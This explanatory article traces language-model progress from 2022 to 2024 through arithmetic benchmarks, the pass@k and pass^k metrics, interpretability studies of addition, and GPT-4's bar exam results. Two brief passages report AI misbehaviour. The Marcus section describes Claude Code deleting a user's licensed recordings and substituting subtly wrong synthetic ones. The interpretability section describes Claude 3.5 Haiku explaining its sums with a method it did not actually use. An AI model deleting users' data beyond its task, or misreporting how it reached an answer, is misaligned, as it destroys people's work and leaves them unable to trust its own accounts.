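# Capability milestones of language models, 2022 to 2024: arithmetic, bar exams, software and graduate-level science

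## The four milestones and how a language model takes a test

A large language model is a computer program that takes in a passage of text and produces words that plausibly follow. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. Researchers track the models' progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and with exams that people take. Between 2022 and 2024, scores rose quickly in arithmetic, law, programming and science. Most people outside the field heard about this progress as a series of four milestones.

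The most widely read version of the four milestones comes from Matt Shumer, co-founder of OthersideAI, a small AI company. In *Something Big Is Happening*, Shumer (2026) told friends and family outside the industry that AI could not do basic arithmetic reliably in 2022, could pass the bar exam by 2023, and could write working software and explain science at graduate level by 2024. He added that some of the best engineers had handed over most of their coding to AI by late 2025, and that new models in February 2026 made the earlier ones seem obsolete. The timeline leads to his forecast that, within one to five years, AI will do to law, finance, medicine and other office work what it has done to programming. *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), an abridged version for the magazine Fortune, kept the forecast and dropped the dated steps.

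Shumer published the essay on 9 February 2026. Three days later, Kahn (2026), in *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers*, reported that it had drawn more than 55 million views in 24 hours on the social network X. The lawyer Ralph Losey (2026) borrowed Shumer's title for his rejoinder, *Something Big Is Happening*, which reports more than 80 million views within days and disputes the significance of the bar exam result.

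Other people in the industry give much the same account. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, starts from three years earlier, when AI struggled with elementary school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code. Fortune (2026) judged Amodei's own forecasts largely accurate about which capabilities would arrive and less so about their effects. Jack Clark (2026), another Anthropic co-founder, begins the lecture published as *Import AI 458* with a graph of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 40 benchmarks. Clark then lists achievements, starting with the bar exam in March 2023, followed by silver and then gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, new proofs with an AI co-author, and finally a model that finds unknown flaws in software.

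A list like that is easier to picture than an index, but its entries differ in kind (an exam, a contest, a piece of research), and each has its own rule for what counts as success.

### Marcus's reply

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of cognitive science at New York University and a long-standing critic of language models, answered Shumer almost immediately. In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, he called the essay "weaponized hype" and said Shumer got facts wrong, especially about reliability. Shumer had described asking for an app, walking away for four hours and coming back to a finished product that was usually perfect. Marcus objected that Shumer gave no data showing that the latest systems can write whole complex apps without errors.

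Marcus's most specific complaint is about Shumer's use of measurements from METR, an organisation that tracks how long a task AI can complete without human help. Shumer cites the rapid growth in that length but, as Marcus points out, doesn't mention that the criterion is 50% correct or that the tasks are about coding, not work in general. METR also has a stricter 80% threshold, but as Kahn remarks, most businesses do not want a system that fails one time in five either.

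Marcus contrasts Shumer's experience with other people's. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who is often optimistic about AI, found Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code sometimes perfect and sometimes maddening. It once deleted recordings of English speech sounds that Piper had permission to use and replaced them with synthetic ones that were all subtly wrong. Marcus concedes that the newest systems had changed in the months before the essay, and that users could now leave them to run on their own far more than before. A programmer friend of his agreed, but stressed that this was only sometimes true. The friend thought the improvement made the systems more dangerous, because people stop checking a tool that usually looks right.

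Neither side gives a success rate. Shumer's good Monday and Piper's bad day are both anecdotes, and a system that succeeds nine times in ten would produce plenty of each. Marcus is also disputing what Shumer wrote about 2026, not the steps from 2022 to 2024, but his objection applies to those steps too. In the first step, Shumer judges the models of 2022 by their reliability, and they fail because they got sums wrong too often, even though they got many right. In the second step, a pass is enough, and nobody asks whether the model would pass every time or how many of its individual answers a client could have relied on. This change of standard makes the progress look larger.

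### Three meanings of "can do"

"AI can multiply" might mean that a model has multiplied two numbers correctly at least once, that it usually gets the product right, or that it is right so consistently that someone can use the result without checking. Ordinary speech does not separate these meanings, and much of the disagreement over AI progress comes from one side asserting the weakest while the other denies the strongest.

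In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) compares this to shooting free throws, which he can do in the sense that he can throw the ball and will sometimes sink one. A 70% success rate would be great for free throws but is useless for multiplication, because 47,323 × 19,223 is 909,690,029 and a close answer is still wrong.

Researchers have a measure for each reading. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, a Google paper on how consistently models handle easy tasks, use all three. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt does. Pass^k, with the k as an exponent, is the chance that all k attempts succeed. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, then

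pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

With four attempts the formulas give the following figures, which are pure arithmetic and describe no particular model.

| Success rate of one attempt (pass@1) | At least one success in four (pass@4) | Four successes in four (pass^4) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 6% |
| 70% | 99% | 24% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 66% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 96% |

A 70% shooter is therefore almost certain to make at least one of four throws and will make all four about a quarter of the time. A writer who reports only one of these figures can make the player look superb or hopeless.

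This is more complicated on real benchmarks because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a model always solves 70 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 30. Its pass@4, pass@1 and pass^4 are then all 70%, and a user who learns which 70 it solves can rely on it for those. A second model with a 70% chance of solving each task has the same pass@1, but a user can't rely on it for any task. Averaging single attempts doesn't distinguish the two models, which is why Kelly and colleagues repeat each question. They also test closely related variants of each question, since a model may solve one version every time and fail another.

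The relevant reading depends on how the model is used. One success in a thousand is enough if a machine can recognise it, as when a proof checker verifies a mathematical argument. Automated payroll has to work nearly every time, so the right-hand column is the closer guide. Kelly and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks, which report pass@1 or pass@k, measure the best that models can do without showing how often they fall short of it.

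### How a model produces an answer

Unlike a calculator, which gives the same product every time, a language model has a success rate because of how it picks its words.

The prompt is the text that a user or tester supplies. The model breaks it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate to come next. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the computation for the next token. An answer of 300 tokens takes 300 draws. The scores depend on billions of numerical settings, which the developer adjusts during training so that the model gets better at predicting text and, later, at giving answers that people rate as helpful.

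A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. If token i has the score z_i, its probability at temperature T is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

In an invented example, a model given the prompt "9 × 7 =" assigns a score of 3 to "63", 2 to "56" and 1 to "72", with every other token too low to count. At temperature 1 it answers 63 about 67% of the time, 56 about 24% and 72 about 9%. Halving the temperature raises the share of 63 to 87%, and doubling it lowers the share to 51%. As the temperature approaches zero, the program takes the top token each time. This makes the output repeatable, or nearly so, but no more likely to be correct if the top token is wrong. If "56" had scored highest, the model would be wrong on every run.

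### How a tester turns an answer into a score

A tester first has to decide what goes into the prompt. It can contain only the question, which is called zero-shot prompting, or a few solved examples followed by the question, which is called few-shot prompting. The examples show the kind of answer the tester wants and its format, and the model tends to follow the pattern because it works by continuing text. They don't change the model's parameters.

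The tester may also ask for a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer. This can help because a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token. A model that must state the product of two five-digit numbers straight away has to do the whole multiplication within only a few tokens, but if it writes down the partial products first, it can use them when producing later tokens. The written steps may not faithfully record how the model reached its answer, and most benchmarks mark only the result.

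The next step is to extract the answer. A model may write three paragraphs where the answer key has a single number, so a small program has to find the answer in the text. It might take the last number, or the letter after the words "the answer is". Extraction can fail even when the model is right. If the correct answer is 1,204 and the model ends with "so 1,204 apples remain, or roughly 1,200", a program that takes the last number will extract 1,200 and mark the solution wrong. For multiple-choice questions, some testers skip the written answer and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D.

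A person or a program then marks the answer. The strictest common rule, exact match, gives credit only if the whole answer is right. Programming benchmarks run the model's code against a set of tests. Law has no equivalent of a compiler, which rejects broken code automatically. Essays need a human grader or a second language model, which makes the marking uncertain. Kahn gives an example from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, in which human experts agreed with one another about the quality of AI output only about 71% of the time, and the automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

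A score also means little without its chance level, the score that random guessing would earn. The chance level is close to zero on questions that ask for a number and 25% on questions with four options, so a model that scores 25% on the latter has done no better than guessing. If a model can answer a fraction k of the four-option questions and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 40% then corresponds to k = 20%, and a score of 62.5% to k = 50%. This correction is rough, because models can often rule out an option or two and so seldom guess blindly. A multiple-choice test also records only which option a model picked, so it doesn't show that the models of 2024 could explain graduate-level science, as Shumer says they could.

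Scores are also less precise on tests with fewer questions. On a test of 200 questions, the score of a model whose true success rate is 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a gap of two or three points between two models may be luck.

### The models

A handful of models recur in the record of these years.

- **GPT-3.5** (OpenAI, 2022) is the family of models behind ChatGPT at its launch in November 2022.
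- **GPT-4** (OpenAI, March 2023) is the model in the bar exam step.
- **Claude 3** (Anthropic, March 2024) came in three sizes: Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from smallest to largest.
- **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** (Anthropic, June 2024) got a substantial upgrade in October 2024 under the same name, so a score for it needs a date.
- **o1** (OpenAI, preview in September 2024, full version in December) was OpenAI's first reasoning model, meaning one that its developer trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to work at length before answering.
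- **o3** (OpenAI) is its successor. OpenAI announced it with test scores in December 2024 and released it in April 2025.

By late 2026, far stronger systems had replaced all of these, and AI had contributed to computer-checked results on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics and on the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Kelly and colleagues found that the strongest models still occasionally failed tasks that most people find easy, mainly ones that involve looking at a picture.

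## Arithmetic: doing sums reliably and solving word problems

Shumer's first step, that AI could not do basic arithmetic reliably in 2022, matches what critics wrote at the time. Marcus complained that year in Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think* that OpenAI's GPT-3 often wrote fluent prose but struggled with basic arithmetic. It is harder to say what improved afterwards, because people use "arithmetic" to mean both doing sums and solving word problems.

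An exact calculation, such as Marcus's 47,323 × 19,223, needs no interpretation, and a pocket calculator can do it. A word problem describes a situation and leaves the solver to work out which sums to do. For example, if a call from a phone booth costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, a 60-minute call costs $6 plus $25, or $31. Setting up these sums is harder than doing them. The standard benchmark of such problems is GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K), which OpenAI released in 2021 with 7,473 problems for training and 1,319 for testing. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) points out that GSM8K mixes language understanding, multi-step reasoning and computation, so a wrong answer doesn't reveal which of them failed.

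Competition problems involve little heavy calculation, but the solver has to work out how to approach them. The MATH benchmark, also from 2021, has 12,500 problems from American high-school contests. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 15 questions, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer, so a guess is very unlikely to be right.

GPT-4 did well on grade-school word problems but poorly on contest problems and three-digit multiplication. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it scored 92.0% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. On the AMC 10, a multiple-choice mathematics contest, it got 5 of 25 questions right, the expected result of guessing at random among five options. This earned it 30 points, fewer than the 37.5 it would have received for leaving every question blank, because the contest gives 1.5 points for each blank.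 In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to multiply pairs of three-digit numbers, and it was right 59% of the time.

### Why calculation was hard

Language models' trouble with arithmetic starts with how they split numbers into tokens. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, has a single token for every number up to 999 and splits longer numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 47323 becomes 473 and 23. The token 473 stands for 47,300 here but for 473,000 in 473230, so the model has to infer place value from the length of the number. Other models split numbers differently. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) lists single tokens for numbers up to 361 in GPT-J and up to 557 in Pythia-6.9B, two older open models.

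Carrying adds a second difficulty, because models write from left to right and carries move from right to left. The sum of 45,556 and 54,443 is 99,999, but adding one to either number makes it 100,000, so the first digit depends on the last column. A model that answers immediately has to work out every carry before it writes the first digit. Some researchers avoid this by writing numbers backwards in the training data, units first, as in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025).

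In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) gave two small open models sums such as 147 + 562 and varied the length of the numbers. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer and as the sums required more carries.

A model without a chain of thought also has nowhere to write down intermediate results. Multiplying two five-digit numbers by the school method takes 25 one-digit products, plus the carries and the addition of five partial products. Even meaningless output may help a little. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 did better at arithmetic with filler tokens, which carry no information about the problem.

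### How errors compound

Each step a model writes out is also another chance to go wrong. If each of n steps is right with independent probability p, the probabilities multiply, as with pass^k, and the whole calculation is right with probability p^n.

| Chance of getting one step right | All of 5 steps right | All of 30 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 4% |
| 99% | 95% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 97% |

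The same formula applies to the digits of an answer. A model that gets each of five digits right 90% of the time produces a fully correct number 59% of the time. At 99% per digit, that rises to 95%. Exact-match scoring counts an answer with four correct digits out of five as wrong, so steady improvement per digit can look like a leap in the score. This matters in the dispute over whether models gain abilities suddenly.

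Real errors are not independent, and a model can also recover from one. Dziri and colleagues allow for recovery by luck. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step and c the most that the chance of stumbling from a wrong intermediate result back to a right one can be. If s_n is the chance of being right after n steps, then

s_n ≤ (1 − ε)·s_{n−1} + c·(1 − s_{n−1}),

and for long calculations the upper limit settles at c/(c + ε). With ε at 1% and c at 0.1%, that is about 9%. They conclude that models which produce one word after another may be inherently bad at long problems.

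The limit depends on c, the chance that a model corrects a mistake at the next step. This chance is tiny for a model that simply carries on from a wrong number, but a model that corrects half its mistakes at the next step has a c of 50%, which puts the limit at 98%. The theorem described the models of early 2023 rather well, but it is a poor guide to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which go back and correct their mistakes.

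### Multiplication by length of number

In experiments run from January to May 2023 for *Faith and Fate*, Dziri and colleagues asked GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two other models to multiply numbers of up to five digits. When multiplying two three-digit numbers, ChatGPT got 55% right and GPT-4 59%. Accuracy dropped to nearly zero as the numbers grew. Solved examples barely helped the models, and examples with full working helped only until the numbers got long.

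To test whether the models had simply seen too little multiplication, the team fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. Training it on written-out working gave the same pattern. Small networks sometimes learn a general method long after their training score has stopped improving, so the team kept training, at a cost of $50,000 for plain answers and $40,000 for written-out working, but the model still failed on larger problems.

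The researchers also checked the models' working line by line. The models mostly got single steps right and went wrong by building on earlier mistakes. In one setting, multiplying four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed working that contained at least one error, so the model can't have relied on that working alone. The models also picked up shortcuts. For example, multiplying 3 by 3 shows that 47,323 × 19,223 ends in 9, and the opening digits of the two numbers give a fair idea of how the product begins.

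Dziri and colleagues take this as evidence that language models match fragments of calculations they have seen instead of learning the procedure. The evidence is strong for GPT-3, since a pupil who had learned long multiplication could also multiply numbers one digit longer. It is weaker on what training can achieve, because they tried only one kind of training, in which the model imitates examples.

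In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, researchers trained models to multiply using a mixture of bare answers and answers with full working. When only 10% or 25% of the examples included working, the models got almost nothing right after ordinary training if they always chose the most likely token. With random sampling, some models' accuracy roughly matched the share of worked examples, which suggests that they could multiply when they happened to write out the steps. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy from about zero to 100%, apparently by getting the models to write out the steps every time.

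### What happens inside a model when it adds

Researchers have also studied how models do arithmetic internally. They record the values passed between a model's layers, look for structure in them, and then alter the values to see whether the answer changes.

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that models represent numbers partly through patterns that repeat at different rates, like the hands of a clock. The slow patterns give the approximate size of the answer, and the fast ones determine details such as whether it is odd or even. Models that learned addition without first learning from ordinary text used only the slow patterns and were less accurate.

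Kantamneni and Tegmark give a fuller account for sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of all 10,000 such sums right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. Each model represents a number a through a itself together with

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

When plotted, these values form a helix, a curve that rises as it circles. To add, the model in effect turns a dial. On the dial with ten positions, 36 is at 6. Adding 59 turns the dial nine more places to 5, the last digit of 95. In GPT-J, some of the middle layers copy the two numbers to the position where the answer will appear, later layers combine them, and the last layers turn the result into a token. Removing the helix from GPT-J's internal state damaged its addition about as much as removing the entire state at that point, which is good evidence that the model uses the helix to add.

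Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once, one estimating the size of the answer and the other working out the last digit exactly. When asked how it got 95, Claude describes carrying the one, the method it would have found in human explanations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues say that the technique behind this finding gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are the successes.

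Kantamneni and Tegmark think this method is an algorithm, but they also cite earlier work by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, who attribute arithmetic in the same kind of model to a collection of rules of thumb in individual neurons. Combining a rough size with an exact last digit could fit either description. Those two facts nearly determine the answer to a two-digit sum, but they leave most of the digits of a ten-digit product open. That would explain why models so often get the beginning and end of a long product right and the middle wrong.

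Research on longer sums, which need carries, is newer. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) finds that the key variables at each digit are the sum of the column, the carry coming in and the correct digit, much as in addition on paper. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) finds that in models that do arithmetic well, one type of component moves information between positions and another combines it, while models that struggle lack this division.

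### Word problems: from 18% to 92%

Models improved much faster on word problems, and the first big gain came from changing the prompt, without a new model. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave PaLM, then the company's largest language model, eight solved examples before each GSM8K question. PaLM scored 17.9% when the examples contained only answers and 56.9% when they also showed the working, which led PaLM to write out its own. Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google trained further on mathematical and scientific text, reached 58.8% the same year.

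| Model | Year | GSM8K score | Solved examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 2022 | 17.9% | 8, answers only |
| PaLM | 2022 | 56.9% | 8, with working |
| Minerva | 2022 | 58.8% | 8, with working |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 57.1% | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 92.0% | 5, with working |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 95.2% | 8, with working |
| o1-preview | 2024 | 94.9% | 8, with working |

Models in 2022 could already solve more than half of these problems. But the same model could score 18% or 57% depending on the prompt, which makes it hard to describe progress with a simple yearly timeline.

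GPT-4's 92.0% on GSM8K needs a further qualification because OpenAI included part of the GSM8K and MATH training sets in GPT-4's training data. They made up a tiny share of the total, and OpenAI checked the training data for test questions, estimating an overlap of about 1%. But GPT-4 had still trained on problems by the same writers in the same style. OpenAI recommended reading the score as something "in-between true few-shot transfer and full benchmark-specific tuning". The best earlier system with benchmark-specific tuning had scored 87.3%, so on this reading GPT-4's lead was between about 5 points and the 33 that separate it from Minerva. The comparison with GPT-3.5 is also inexact, because OpenAI lists chain-of-thought prompting only for GPT-4.

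### GSM-Symbolic: changing the names and numbers

By 2024 the best models scored about 95% on GSM8K, and researchers wondered how much of that score came from familiarity with the questions. One group wrote a new set of questions in the same style, called GSM1k. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 of the original questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 questions. They tested 25 models. They also made harder versions with one or two extra conditions, and a version called GSM-NoOp, which adds to each question a remark that should not affect the answer.

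In the researchers' best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
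| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were reproducing steps from their training data rather than reasoning. The three changes to the questions should be judged separately.

Changing the names and numbers in the questions made little difference to the best models, with GPT-4o losing a tenth of a point. Some smaller models lost more, and Ivanova and colleagues suggest this was because the new numbers were larger. One original question has a total of 62 toys, for example, but the template based on it draws totals between 100 and 500. The researchers estimate that, on this template, Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums right 82.1% of the time with Apple's numbers and 86.6% of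 the time with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point gap is about three-quarters the size of the model's 5.9-point drop on the whole benchmark, but one template is weak evidence.

They also object to the alarm over scores that vary between sets of 100 questions. A model that answers each question correctly with probability 90% will produce scores with a standard deviation of 3 points by chance alone. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that someone who understands a problem should solve it every time, whatever names it uses. That is a fair point about names, but people also make mistakes when the numbers change.

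Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models, using statistics that allow for some templates being harder than others. Only 8 models showed a significant change, and the larger numbers accounted for half of those cases. The authors also tried four other prompt formats, and for five of the eight models the effect was no longer significant under any of them. Two of these formats asked for Python code, but the other two only changed the wording and layout of the solved examples, so the larger numbers can't fully explain the effect. A drop that is not statistically significant may still be real, and most of the 25 models in the original study did worse on the new questions. But they were all tested on the same 100 templates, and a slightly harder set of questions would lower all their scores.

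The extra conditions are a more serious problem, and calculation errors cannot be the main reason models fail on them. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked every equation that Gemma 2 9B wrote out on the questions with two extra conditions and found 97.1% of them correct. If such a question takes six equations, the p^n formula predicts a score of about 84% from calculation errors alone. Gemma scored 41.8%, so it was mostly setting up the wrong sums. The small models of 2024 had this weakness, but it had nearly gone in o1-preview, which lost two points.

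The effect of adding irrelevant remarks to questions depends on whether the remarks really are irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a March 2026 rerun of Apple's study, used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new remarks for 1,000 questions because Apple had not published its own. On the 945 usable questions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as the original study reported. GPT-5.5 then screened the remarks and kept only the 117 that could not reasonably affect the answer. On those, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

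GPT-4o was in the original study, and the rerun used the version from August 2024, so its recovery can't be due to progress since then, and many of the generated remarks must have been ambiguous. If a question mentions that the goods cost €12 each last month, a solver may fairly wonder why. But a language model decided which remarks were confusing, and it may have removed the very ones that confuse language models. A second screening model agreed with it only modestly and would have kept 36% of the remarks instead of 12%, although the losses were negligible on its selection too. With 117 questions, a real loss of a few points could also go unnoticed. o1-mini's answer was wrong on any reading, because the five small kiwis still count as kiwis.

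### Competition mathematics

Minerva scored 33.6% on MATH in 2022, or 50.3% when Google sampled many solutions and took the most common answer. Forecasters had expected a much lower score a year earlier. In 2023, GPT-4 still did poorly on the AMC 10.

Reasoning models changed this within about a year. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of that year's AIME questions on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per question. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a scoring program to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. In December OpenAI announced o3 with a score of 96.7%, which left almost no room for further improvement on AIME.

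The 74% is o1's score when it is asked each question once. The higher scores required far more computation and a way of choosing among its answers. AIME has only 15 questions, so each is worth almost 7 percentage points. But going from 12% to 74% means solving about nine more questions, which is too large a gain to be explained by luck.

### Calculators, code and the position in 2026

A model that can't multiply can still use a calculator or a Python interpreter if the software around it provides one. The model writes an expression such as 47323*19223, the interpreter runs it, and the software adds the result to the prompt. Researchers published several methods of this kind around the end of 2022, and in July 2023 OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users a version that could run Python. In terms of the p^n formula, one call to the interpreter replaces dozens of error-prone steps with one, in which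 the model must copy the numbers correctly and choose the right operation.

When a model has no tools, its accuracy on sums depends on whether it may write out its working. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested leading models on sums and counted an answer as correct only if its first 15 significant digits were right.

| Model and reasoning setting | Addition | Multiplication | Standard deviation |
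|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 76.6% | 14.2% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5, maximal | 98.4% | 97.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, minimal | 82.2% | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, maximal | 91.0% | 42.2% | 8.8% |

GPT-5 with a long chain of thought could do sums that it almost always got wrong when it had to answer quickly. But errors still compounded in longer calculations such as standard deviations, which take a series of additions and multiplications and a square root. GPT-5 got only about a third of the standard deviations right, even at its maximum setting.

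Without written reasoning, models can do only slightly harder arithmetic than they could in 2023. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* reports that by July 2026 most models could multiply three-digit numbers this way more than 90% of the time, but five-digit multiplication was still beyond even the best of them. Shumer's "could not do it reliably" therefore still applies in 2026 to models working with long enough numbers and no written reasoning, but it is out of date for chatbots that can reason at length or run code.

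Running code prevents errors in calculation but not in setting up the problem. Długosz and colleagues cite work by Safal Shrestha and colleagues, who put much larger numbers into GSM8K questions and found that models often reasoned worse even when Python did the sums. A calculator would not have helped o1-mini with the question about Oliver's kiwis either, because it would have added the same 44, 58 and 83 and returned 185.

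## Licensing exams: what it meant that GPT-4 passed the bar

Shumer's second step, that AI could pass the bar exam by 2023, is easier to check than the first because a licensing exam has a pass mark. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed in March 2023, and even the critic who examined the result most closely accepts that it probably did. OpenAI also claimed at the time that GPT-4's score put it in the top 10% of test takers. The press repeated this second claim widely, and it is the one in dispute.

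### The Uniform Bar Exam

Each American state decides who may practise law there, and nearly all require a bar exam. Candidates usually have seven years of higher education and often pay for a preparation course, yet about one in five fails on the first attempt. Most states have adopted the Uniform Bar Examination (UBE), which the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes. It takes 12 hours over two days.

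| Part | Tasks | Time | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 200 questions with four options each | 6 hours | 200 |
| Essays | 6 essays | 3 hours | 120 |
| Performance test | 2 longer pieces of legal work | 3 hours | 80 |

A multiple-choice question typically describes a small dispute. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (Bommarito and Katz, 2022) quotes a sample in which a driver sues a railroad after a train hit the car at an unguarded crossing. The railroad wants to call a local resident who wasn't there that day but will testify that the trains always sound their whistle. Candidates must decide whether the court may hear this testimony. Two of the four options are yes and two are no, each with a different reason. The correct answer is yes, because the testimony is evidence of a routine practice. Candidates have under two minutes for each question.

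For the essays, candidates spot the legal issues in about a page of facts and apply rules from memory. For the performance test, they get the facts in a file and the law in a small library of cases and statutes from an invented state, and they write a document that a junior lawyer might produce, such as a memo. Under the instructions, they must read every case as if it were new, because one that looks familiar may differ from the real version.

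Generally only the total score counts, so good multiple-choice answers can make up for weak essays. Each jurisdiction sets its own pass mark. The most common is 270, but it is 260 in Alabama and Minnesota, 266 in New York and Illinois, and 273 in Arizona. A score of 262 is therefore enough to pass in Minnesota but not in New York.

### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

Bommarito and Katz, two law professors, gave the multiple-choice part of the bar exam to GPT-3.5 in December 2022. They ran 107 practice exams with seven styles of prompt. The best style asked the model to rank its top three choices, and with the best settings its first choice was right 50.3% of the time. Students average 68%, and random guessing would score 25%. The right answer was among the model's top two choices 71% of the time, so its second choice was often right when its first was wrong. Further training on 200 practice questions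 made the model worse. Bommarito and Katz thought it quite possible that a model would pass within 18 months.

It took about three months. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and several older models on the whole Uniform Bar Exam. Its first draft came out in March 2023, the same month as GPT-4. The last column of the table below corrects the scores for blind guessing.

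| Test taker | Multiple-choice score | Share of answers known, after correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 34.2% | 12% |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 45.1% | 27% |
| ChatGPT (early version) | 49.2% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | 75.7% | 68% |
| Average student | 68.0% | 57% |

GPT-3.5 scored lower here than the 50.3% reported in December because the new figure averages results across prompts and settings, while the old one came from the best combination of them. The team also used a newer practice exam. OpenAI checked GPT-4's training data for the questions and reported that it did not contain them.

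GPT-4 did better than students in five of the seven subjects. It got 88% of the contracts questions right, compared with 70% for students. It did worse than students in torts (65% against 71%) and slightly worse in constitutional law.

For the written parts, Katz and colleagues used questions from the July 2022 exam and gave the model each sub-question separately because it wrote fuller answers that way. Two of them, a law professor and a practising attorney, marked the answers out of 6, where a 4 generally counts as a pass. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 on both the essays and the performance test, while ChatGPT averaged 3.0 on the essays and 2.8 on the performance test.

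One essay question was about expert testimony, which a federal rule admits only if it meets four conditions. GPT-4 discussed all four, while ChatGPT's slightly longer answer left one out and then digressed to a different rule. GPT-4 also made serious mistakes. It wrongly divided the assets of an invalid trust, misread a question about which court could hear a case, and mishandled the Rule Against Perpetuities, a notoriously difficult part of property law. The team had expected GPT-4 to struggle more with the performance test than with the essays, because it had to apply the invented state's law instead of real law, but it mostly managed this.

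The three parts gave GPT-4 157, 84 and 56 points, 297 in total, and ChatGPT 213. OpenAI's own figure for GPT-4 is 298.

GPT-4 passed by a fairly comfortable margin. It scored 157 points on the multiple-choice part, so it needed another 113 to reach 270, an average of about 3.4 out of 6 on the written work. Arizona's pass mark of 273 would take about 3.5. For GPT-4 to fail there, the two markers would have had to be too generous by about 0.7 of a mark on average. But GPT-4 couldn't have passed on multiple choice alone. If it had written only as well as ChatGPT, it would have scored in the mid-250s and failed everywhere.

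### Top 10% of whom?

A candidate passes the bar exam by reaching a fixed score. A percentile is the share of a group that scored lower, so it depends on who is in the group. The National Conference of Bar Examiners publishes no percentiles for the Uniform Bar Exam. Katz and colleagues noted in a footnote to their draft that GPT-4's score would approach the 90th percentile on a chart available online. OpenAI described the score as "around the top 10% of test takers" in the abstract of its GPT-4 technical report.

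Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the source of the percentile. OpenAI reported taking such percentiles from official score distributions, but none of the sources it lists covers the UBE. The chart that matches is from the February 2019 Illinois bar exam. Illinois had not yet adopted the UBE, but its own exam was similar.

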